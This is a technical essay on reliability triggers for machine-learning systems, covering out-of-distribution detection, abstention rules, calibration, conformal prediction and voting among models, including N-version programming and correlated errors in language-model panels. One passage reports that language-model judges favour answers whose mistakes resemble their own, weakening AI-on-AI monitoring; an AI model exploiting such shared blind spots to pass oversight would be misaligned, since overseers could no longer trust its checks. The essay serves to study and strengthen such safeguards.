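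Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, which seems too strong. The oracle can draw only a flat boundary through the features of one layer, and a curved boundary or information from earlier layers might do better. Real detectors, which never get labelled foreign examples, did worse than even this oracle. Much of that shortfall came from irrelevant features. Across four smaller networks, keeping only the features most useful against a particular foreign set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 percentage points on average. But selecting the best features for one foreign set made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't make that selection without knowing which foreign inputs the system will meet.

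With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the softmax and energy scores let through more than 60% of foreign ones, averaged over 14 networks and several foreign sets. Close-ups of striped textures scored much like familiar images. These misses are serious because none of the network's labels could be correct for a foreign image.

Some of the other evidence matters less for a reversion trigger. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label may be correct. The scores often flagged these photographs and barely separated them from out-of-distribution ones (AUROC about 0.6). Flagging the ambiguous photographs is a mistake for OOD detection, since they come from the training distribution. But a network is also more likely to err on an ambiguous input, so an alarm may be useful. In a language test, the scores accepted over 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI,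 a dataset the model was not trained on. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have been right about many of those pairs.

The team also rejects the idea that Bayesian methods, which represent uncertainty about a network's parameters, solve the problem. With unlimited familiar data, this uncertainty disappears even though strange inputs can still occur. In their experiment, a Bayesian version of a network's final layer became worse at detection as the training set grew. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, reports much better results from a method that covers far more of the network. Roughly speaking, it changes the parameters in ways that barely affect the network's answers on the training data, then measures how much the answer to the new input changes. Miani claims state-of-the-art out-of-distribution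 detection for large models.

The two findings are compatible. A large data set can determine the relatively few parameters of a final layer, but a big network usually has many parameters that its training data don't determine. Because the method uses all the layers, it might also distinguish inputs whose final-layer features overlap. Beating other detectors doesn't show that the method catches enough unfamiliar inputs to serve as a trigger.

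### Training on examples of the unknown

A designer can add foreign examples to the training set, for instance by giving the network an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but it failed on animals such as hamsters and mice, which are closer to its familiar classes. The extra class works if its examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that turn up later, but a car may meet a different kind each time.

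Another method, called outlier exposure, keeps the original classes and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over them when it receives a foreign image. In Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, this improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look very unlike the foreign photographs used in training. It also reduced the network's accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than 10%. A car using this method could therefore give better warnings about unknown objects but recognise fewer pedestrians in fog.

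## Can a model's own uncertainty say when it should abstain?

Unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error, so a designer may prefer to estimate the model's chance of error on each input and have the model abstain when that chance exceeds a threshold. A rule from 1970 defines the threshold, but estimating the chance of error is much harder, especially in conditions the training data did not cover.

### Chow's rule

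Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of *d*. If the model has a probability *e* of being wrong on an input, its average penalty is *e* for answering and *d* for abstaining. The model should therefore answer only if *e* is at most *d*. This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

With *d* = 0.05, the model should answer only if it is at least 95% likely to be right. Suppose it assigns a confidence of 0.97 to each input in a group but is right on only 85% of them. It answers them all because 0.97 is above the limit, and its error rate is 15%, three times the accepted risk. On 1,000 such inputs it makes 150 errors, while abstaining on all of them would have counted as only 50.

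*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the limit the true probability lies, so some wrong estimates do no harm. If the model had been right on 96% or 99% of the inputs, answering would still have been the right decision. For estimates that are wrong enough to change the decision, *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate limit for each class. A model that is overconfident about cyclists but not about cars could then have a stricter limit for cyclists.

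### Risk and coverage

The costs can be hard to state. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of disengaging an automated driving system. Instead of assigning costs, they set a target error rate for selective prediction, in which the model answers only when a score passes a threshold.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines coverage as the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk as its error rate on those inputs. Their product is the residual hazard, the share of all inputs that the model answers wrongly. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold for answering changes. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains that a designer can cap the risk and maximise coverage, or set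 a minimum coverage and minimise the risk.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method takes a trained classifier and a separate set of labelled examples, ranks the examples by their top softmax probability, and tries a series of thresholds. For each threshold, it counts the errors among the examples the classifier would answer and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. For a single threshold chosen in advance, 688 answers without an error would support a bound of 1% at 99.9% confidence, because a classifier with a 1% error rate would answer that many correctly only once in a thousand tries. A bound of 0.1% would require about 6,900 error-free answers.

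The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10, where the classifier's error rate without abstention was about 6.5%.

| Target error rate | Coverage | Error rate on answered images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

To meet the 1% target, the classifier abstained on 21% of the images. The published figures imply that it would have been right on nearly three quarters of those, so it withheld correct answers on about 16% of all images. The guarantee also assumes that images in service come from the same distribution as the labelled examples.

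El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a classifier could avoid all errors by abstaining. Their strategy answers only when all the classifiers in a given family that fit the training data agree. If the family contains the correct rule, the strategy never makes an error. For a finite family, the share of abstentions shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. But for the infinite family of classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary, guaranteeing zero errors sometimes means never answering.

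### Deferring to a person

If a person takes over the declined cases, the penalty for abstaining depends on how well that person does. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a penalty, *d*, that can vary from input to input. If the person errs with probability *h* and consulting them adds a penalty of *t*, then *d* = *h* + *t*.

Suppose that asking a radiologist to read a scan is 1% as bad as a wrong reading. If the radiologist errs on 10% of scans of some difficult kind, deferring is as bad as an 11% chance of error, so a model with an 8% chance of error should answer. If the radiologist errs on only 0.5% of another kind, deferring is as bad as a 1.5% chance of error, so a model with a 3% chance of error should defer. A rule that defers whenever the model's chance of error exceeds 5% would give the wrong decision both times.

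Learning to defer means training a system to make this comparison, usually from records of human decisions. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* describes a simpler approach, in which the model guides decisions in easy cases and passes difficult ones to an expert. That works best if the expert finds the difficult cases easier than the model does, but both may fail on a badly blurred scan. The training records also have to reflect the conditions of the handover, since a driver with two seconds to react will do worse than one who has been steering all along.

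### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so it should be right on 97% of the inputs for which it reports 0.97. To measure calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. In the example above, the gap is 0.12.

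The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant *T* before the softmax:

*pᵢ* = exp(*fᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*fⱼ*/*T*).

Engineers choose the *T* that best fits labelled examples held back from training. A value above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing its answer. With two classes, *T* = 2 turns a confidence of 0.97 into 0.85, the correction required for the overconfident model. Its original confidence would have to be about 0.997 to reach Chow's limit of 0.95 after scaling. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern networks are often overconfident and that temperature scaling corrects this well on data like the training data.

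Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful for abstaining. A model that is right on 85% of inputs and reports 0.85 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Under Chow's rule with *d* = 0.05, it would never answer. A badly calibrated model can still rank its answers well, giving right ones higher confidence than wrong ones, and Geifman and El-Yaniv's method requires only a good ranking.

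### Noise and lack of knowledge

A model's prediction may be uncertain because the input doesn't settle the answer, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. A distant smudge in a camera image could be a pedestrian or a post, and even a perfect model might give odds of 60 to 40. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the true distribution *p*(*y*|*x*). Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about that distribution, for instance because the training data contained no vehicles of the kind in view.

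Chow's rule treats uncertainty from a smudged input and uncertainty from lack of knowledge alike, because a wrong answer is equally bad either way. But the first is easier to measure when designing a reversion trigger. The training data usually contain plenty of smudged inputs, so the model can learn how often it errs on them. Lack of knowledge tends to be greatest where there are no examples to learn from, which is also where the trigger matters most.

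The boundary between noise and lack of knowledge depends on the model and its data. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives an example in which adding a second measurement separates two overlapping classes. The second measurement reduces the noise but spreads the same examples over a larger space, leaving more gaps. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not noise and yet remains after any amount of data from deployment, although a single observation of another kind would remove it. For example, records of normal flights may never show the load at which a part breaks, but one bench test could.

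### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble estimates lack of knowledge from disagreement. Engineers train several networks, often five, on the same data but from different random starting values. They run all of them on the new input and average the probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. With two classes, it runs from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for an even split. Writing *H* for entropy and *p*₁, *p*₂, … for the networks' outputs,

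disagreement = *H*(average of the *pⱼ*) − average of the *H*(*pⱼ*).

The first term measures total uncertainty, and the second is the usual estimate of noise. Subtracting the second from the first estimates the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

| Probability of "cat" from each network | Average | Total uncertainty (bits) | Noise estimate (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
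| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The average is the same in the first two rows, so Chow's rule would abstain in both. It would answer in the third row, even if both networks had learned the same mistake from the same data.

Monte Carlo dropout gets varied outputs from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Engineers leave it on in service, run the same input many times with different units off each time, and treat the outputs like those of an ensemble. This avoids training several networks, but the repeated runs take time. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the variation between runs as an abstention score. On CIFAR-10 it did about as well as the plain softmax probability. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, the error rate was over 20% with this score, against 10% with softmax.

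Researchers dispute whether ensembles or dropout measure a model's lack of knowledge. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that ensembles capture the part of this uncertainty that comes from randomness in training, which appears to be the larger part. But networks trained on the same data can share the same gap in knowledge. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites work by Smith and Gal showing that dropout can produce high confidence on inputs far from any training data.

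Epistemic uncertainty may also be a less reliable signal in larger models. A larger network should have more of it, because the data must determine more parameters. But *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) tested ensembles, dropout and a third method, and found that larger networks had less at every training set size. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) also reports that epistemic uncertainty collapses in large models, possibly because a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones, and such averages differ from each other less than the smaller networks do. If so, low disagreement among large networks is weak evidence that they are right.

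Estimates of noise and estimates of lack of knowledge are also hard to tell apart. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments in which the two detected out-of-distribution inputs about equally well. A trigger can work without separating them cleanly, as long as its score is higher on wrong answers than on right ones. But a designer shouldn't assume that low disagreement means an input is inside the competence envelope.

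### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range of answers with a stated chance of containing the true one, whatever model produced the prediction. The split version sets aside some labelled cases for calibration. Suppose that a model estimates the distance to an obstacle, and that its errors on nine calibration cases, in metres and in order of size, are

0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 3.0.

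For 80% coverage with *n* calibration cases, engineers take the error in position 0.8 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. Here that is the eighth, 1.4 metres. If the model estimates a new distance as 40 metres, the interval runs from 38.6 to 41.4. ("Coverage" here means how often the interval contains the truth, not how often the model answers.)

This works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the nine old ones. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than 1.4 metres. A 95% interval would need the tenth of nine errors, which doesn't exist, so the method would return an infinite interval. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 calibration cases.

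The argument assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of them all is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution meet this condition. The method then guarantees at least the stated coverage on average over possible calibration sets and new cases, but not for each particular input or group of inputs. For example, if a tenth of the driving is at night, intervals that always contain the truth by day but only half the time at night still have 95% coverage overall.

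Exchangeability can fail even without a change in conditions. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted the remaining life of simulated jet engines. When they held out whole engines for calibration, 95% intervals contained the true value 96% of the time on new engines. When they held out random readings instead, the figure fell to 90%, because the model had already trained on other readings from the same engines, so its errors on the calibration readings were too small. Video from a car poses the same risk if engineers calibrate on random frames rather than on whole drives.

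Outside the envelope, the calibration errors may be no guide to the new error. If fog makes the distance errors ten times as large, the interval stays at 1.4 metres either side, and the method raises no alarm.

### Repairs for shifting data

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. Lawal and colleagues explain that it keeps its guarantee under covariate shift if the calibration data include the kinds of input that occur in the new conditions and engineers know how much more or less common each kind has become. If the new input resembles nothing in the calibration set, the interval becomes infinite, which amounts to an abstention.

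In five of the team's seven datasets, the severe test lay entirely beyond the range of the training data, and the method abstained on 98% of cases, as a reversion trigger should. But it also often abstained when it could in principle have answered. Under mild shift, it declined 76% of cases in a small dataset on yacht hulls, where weighting reduced the calibration data to the equivalent of only seven cases. Knowing the exact weights didn't help. The method also estimated its weights from a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, which a car entering fog for the first time doesn't have.

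Weighting the inputs can't correct for a change in the relationship between inputs and answers. A method Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021 instead adjusts the prediction intervals as true outcomes arrive. This suits a power forecast, which engineers can check the next day, but is of little use for a pedestrian detector that never receives the right answer.

Other repairs widen the intervals in advance to allow for a shift of limited size. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested several of these on distorted ImageNet photographs. With a 90% target, ordinary split conformal prediction's coverage fell from 87% at the mildest level of noise to 50% at the strongest. The repair that degraded most slowly did so by returning label sets too large to be informative.

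### Uncertainty under shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared the main methods for estimating uncertainty on 16 kinds of image distortion, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions grew. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply under stronger distortion. Ensembles did best under distortion, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. In one test on images of an entirely different kind, most methods gave wrong predictions with high confidence.

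*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pretrained image encoders on satellite photographs with simulated cloud. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the third of five cloud levels and 15% at the fifth. For encoders trained on satellite or aerial images, temperature scaling did not reduce the calibration error at the third level, which was 0.400 without it and 0.403 with it. Ensembles helped only partly, and at the fifth level they made one encoder worse. Their members shared an encoder and differed only in the final layer, which may explain why they did less well than Ovadia's separate networks.

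Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstention can't avoid confident errors, since the gain from declining the least confident 10% of answers fell to zero. Part of that fall comes from the measure itself, because at 15% accuracy even a perfect choice of which 10% to decline would raise accuracy only to about 17%. Their other measure compares the whole risk-coverage curve with that of a perfect ranking. A rough calculation from the average accuracies suggests that ranking answers by confidence closed about three quarters of the gap between a random and a perfect ranking on clear images, half at the third cloud level and under a third at the fifth. Confidence therefore still helped separate right answers from wrong ones under cloud, but much less than on clear images.

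For numerical predictions, Lawal and colleagues report how often nominal 95% intervals contained the truth, averaged over datasets.

| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% |
| Weighted conformal, answered cases only | 96% | 95% | 88% |

Under severe shift, the weighted method abstained on 85% of cases, and its 88% figure comes only from the four datasets where it gave any answers. The ensemble's intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger, but not wide enough. A threshold on their width might still be useful, but the right threshold would depend on errors in the new conditions. Choosing settings on the original data didn't help, because improvements there didn't predict improvements under severe shift.

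Some newer methods produce better-calibrated uncertainty on corrupted or distorted data. In tests on three-dimensional object detection, *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that standard calibration was barely better than none when the sensor data were corrupted. Calibration that also accounted for how common the input's features were in familiar data did consistently better. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a change to the training itself gave lower calibration error than most rival methods at every level of distortion on two image datasets. Neither result guarantees good calibration under kinds of shift that the researchers didn't test.

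Lawal and colleagues argue that any guarantee beyond the range of the data has to come from outside the data. Engineers could use known physical limits on the answer or take a few labelled measurements in the new conditions. If they do neither, the model has to abstain.

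## Can several models vote as flight computers do?

Since the networks in an ensemble can share a gap in knowledge, a designer might combine models from different developers and let them vote, as flight computers do. Voting works well for hardware largely because similar parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that this benefit doesn't automatically carry over to software. A design fault is present from the start, and voting can overrule it only if the other designs fail on different inputs.

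### The cost of sharing half the errors

Suppose three models each err on 10% of inputs, and each input has only one possible wrong answer. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors fall on the same 5% of inputs, where all three give the same wrong answer. On the remaining inputs each model errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%.

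| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three agree on the wrong answer | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Models disagree | 27% | 14% |

Adding more models of the same kind can't bring the majority's error rate below 5%. Shared errors harm a reversion trigger even more. If any disagreement sets off the alarm, independent models let through 1 wrong answer per 1,000 inputs, while models with shared errors let through 50. The models with shared errors more often agree on a wrong answer, as the two frozen sensors on flight 888T did. They also disagree about half as often, so an operator who sees only the disagreement rate would probably think they were the more reliable set.

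### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before anyone proposed a vote among language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system votes on their outputs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs without discussing the task with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

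Six of the 27 programs never failed, and another 17 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). One program from California failed on all 323 inputs that a program from Virginia failed on. The Californian program failed only 936 times in a million, so by chance the two would have shared about 0.3 failures.

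About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result once the computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but missed one possible arrangement. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

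### Why separate authors fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already supplied a mathematical explanation. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes it, their key idea was that inputs vary in difficulty. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. Two independently written programs both fail on that input with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs,

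P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

The first term is the usual prediction for independent failures. The variance adds to it unless every input is equally difficult, so programmers who never communicate will still write programs that fail together more often than independence predicts.

For example, suppose programs fail on 1 input in 1,000 on average. If all inputs are equally difficult, two programs fail together on one input in a million. If instead all the failures come from 1% of inputs, and a tenth of programs fail on each of those, two programs fail together 100 times as often. A vote among three would still help, cutting the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.028%. But on an input that more than half of all programs get wrong, the majority is more likely to fail than a single program. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition for when several versions are better than one.

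### What the defenders of diversity say

Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it. A better way to defend voting is to accept that failures are correlated and ask how much it still helps. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) cites Les Hatton's finding that several versions can be worthwhile even when their failures aren't independent. It also cites Littlewood and Miller's argument that deliberately using different development methods may help. If two methods have difficulty functions *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, their covariance replaces the variance in the formula above. The covariance can be negative, because inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the other.

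Knight and Leveson claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They noted that the Airbus A310 uses two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnects the system if their outputs differ for too long. Like a command and monitor pair, that design only has to detect a failure, because the aircraft can continue safely without the system. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

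Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

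Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of all possible groups never failed. The researchers call this strong evidence for N-version programming, but their counts suggest that voting protects well against one bad program and much less well against a mistake that several programs share. More than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, and any group with two of those is always right. Among the 7,000 groups with at most one flawless program, only 1,548 (22%) had no failures.

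Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Groups of three programs gained 43% of what independent failures would have allowed, and only 27% when one model wrote all three. Changing the prompt or the programming language made less difference than changing the model. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, so tests on ordinary inputs would overstate the protection on edge cases, where it matters most.

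### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

A panel of models can also vote on each answer directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
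| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. The pattern held in a third test, in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions.

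Using random choice as the baseline can make models look more alike than they are, since models with nothing else in common can choose the same plausible wrong option. A voting system fails whatever the reason for the agreement. Mistakes in the answer key matter more, because two models that both give the correct answer then appear to share an error. This would happen most often with the best models, so some of the trend with accuracy could be an artefact.

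Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for accuracy. If *c* is the observed rate of agreement between two models and *c*₀ is the rate expected from independent models with the same accuracies, their similarity is

*κ* = (*c* − *c*₀) / (1 − *c*₀).

*κ* is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical, fully confident ones. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. In the worked example, two models with shared errors agree on 90.5% of inputs, compared with 82% for independent models, so *κ* is about 0.47.

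Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On two sets of questions, similarity rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing architecture may not be enough to reverse it.

The team also had models judge answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. A language model that monitors another may therefore approve mistakes it would have made itself.

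A formula in *Hidden Clones* (2026), a paper on models that combine images and text, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. If *n* models have a pairwise error correlation of *r*, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. The three models in the worked example have a correlation of 0.47, so they are worth about 1.5 votes. Any number of such models would be worth at most 2.1.

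### Newer models

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) found the same problem in more recent models. They asked 28 models to accept or reject items in tasks such as fact-checking and code review. They treated each vote as a hidden score that passes or misses a cutoff, and estimated how strongly the scores of different models were correlated. The correlation averaged about 0.6 among openly available models from different families. For repeated answers from one model the median was 1.00, so asking the same model three times gained almost nothing.

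In a simplified version of their theory, all models have accuracy *p* and the scores have correlation *ρ*. The majority's error rate then approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)

as the panel grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.9 and *ρ* = 0.6 this gives 4.9%. The assumption in the worked example that models share half their errors, which put the floor at 5%, is therefore not extreme.

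Li and Hai also show that a simple majority is often the wrong rule. If accepting a bad item does more harm than rejecting a good one, the panel should require more votes to accept. Setting the required number of votes according to the harm from each kind of error reduced the average loss by 13%, and also allowing for correlation brought the reduction to 16%.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model in a panel fails at once. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), all 67 models were wrong, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine the rate of joint failure for three or more models, so a designer has to measure it directly. The count is small, and a mistake in the answer key or the automatic grading would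 make every model appear wrong. The models may also have given different wrong answers, in which case an alarm triggered by disagreement would still have worked, though no vote could have found the right answer.

The format of the questions mattered too. On 79 science questions with multiple-choice options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the options, there were 10 that every model got wrong. Part of the apparent diversity among models in multiple-choice tests may come from lucky guesses.

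Chen also found that a majority vote among three models was on average less accurate than the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote it. But when the models were similarly accurate, a mixed group did about 3 percentage points better than repeated answers from the single best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Those that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so an alarm that looked for competing wrong answers would seldom have found any.

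Checking the models' confidence may not expose these shared errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models tended to choose the same wrong answers with high confidence, although for one Claude model the overlap could have been chance. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also found that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 agreed on false statements more often than expected by chance.

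### Checks that fail for different reasons

A less accurate check can be a better monitor than another good model if its errors have different causes from the models' errors. Suppose the designer of the three-model panel adds a check that wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, independently of the models. The share of inputs on which a wrong answer passes without an alarm falls from 5% to 1%. A fourth model with the same shared errors would leave it at 5%, even though it errs half as often as the check. However, on about 16% of all inputs, the check also rejects a correct answer on which the three models agree.

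For the runway detector, such a check could come from geometry. The aircraft's position and attitude, together with the surveyed position of the runway, determine where the runway should appear in the image. If the network finds it somewhere else, at least one of the two results is wrong. Fog can mislead every network that uses the camera, but it does not affect the position calculated from satellite navigation. The check would fail if the navigation data were wrong or the map were out of date, but neither fault has much to do with how the network was trained. The check would also not detect a lorry on the runway, because the map does not show vehicles.

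Different sensors can help for the same reason. Radar measures distance from radio echoes, so glare that blinds a camera may not affect it. But if engineers train a camera network and a radar network on the same scenes, and the people who labelled those scenes overlooked trailers, both networks may learn to ignore trailers.

A non-learned check on a language model might run a program the model has written, redo a sum with a calculator or look up a statute in an official database. These checks cover only the parts of an answer that a program can test, so a legal argument can pass them with correct citations and still be unsound.

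Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers look for shared causes of failure and design against them, rather than relying on chance to produce diversity. A designer of learned systems can do the same for fog, missing labels and shared training text, then test whether the proposed check still works when each of these makes the models fail.

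## How reliable are the detectors in tests and on the road?

Many tests of out-of-distribution detectors use images that look nothing like the training data, and these are the easiest to catch. The same detector usually scores worse when testers measure how well it catches the model's mistakes instead of unfamiliar inputs, and worse still when they also penalize false alarms. On the road, the alarm also has to come early enough for a driver to act on it.

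### Near and far foreign images

OpenOOD is a public benchmark that runs many out-of-distribution detectors on the same networks and images. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), Zhang, Yang and colleagues divide the out-of-distribution images into near and far. For a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the far images include close-ups of textures and photographs of wild plants. The near images show things that resemble those classes but don't belong to them. The table gives approximate AUROCs for three detectors on a standard network, ResNet-50. One of them, activation shaping, discards the weaker features before computing a score.

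| Detector | Near images | Far images |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Activation shaping | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Activation shaping beats the old softmax score by about 11 points on far images but by only about 2 on near ones. The nearest-neighbour detector beats softmax on far images but does worse on near ones. A paper that tested only far images could therefore report large progress even if detection on near images had barely improved.

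If the scores for familiar and foreign images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 must reject about 20% of familiar images to catch 95% of foreign ones, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.78 must reject about 71%. Near images are probably the more relevant test for a car, which is more likely to encounter an unusual kind of bicycle than a close-up of striped cloth.

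The benchmark also has a version that counts photographs of familiar classes as familiar even under covariate shift, such as blurring. Scores fall sharply in this version because many detectors react to a change of style much as they react to a new kind of object.

### Counting mistakes

Guerin and colleagues found in experiments that good results on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can give a false impression of safety. They want testers to score a monitor on whether it discards the network's wrong predictions. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a network handles 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images taken in unfamiliar weather.

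| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 900 | 100 |
| Unfamiliar weather | 600 | 400 |

A perfect OOD detector rejects all the images in the second row and none in the first. Its AUROC is 1 for detecting unfamiliar images but only 0.70 for detecting errors, because it accepts 100 wrong answers and rejects 600 right ones.

Another detector might reject 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones in any weather. It would also let 100 wrong answers through but reject only 150 right ones. It would look poor in an OOD test, catching 38% of the unfamiliar images with a false-alarm rate of 17%. An engineer comparing the two by OOD score would therefore pick the one that rejects four times as many right answers and lets through just as many wrong ones.

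Guerin and colleagues also found that removing erroneous samples from a monitor's training data improves the monitor. A monitor trained on data that includes the network's mistakes may learn to treat them as normal and accept similar ones.

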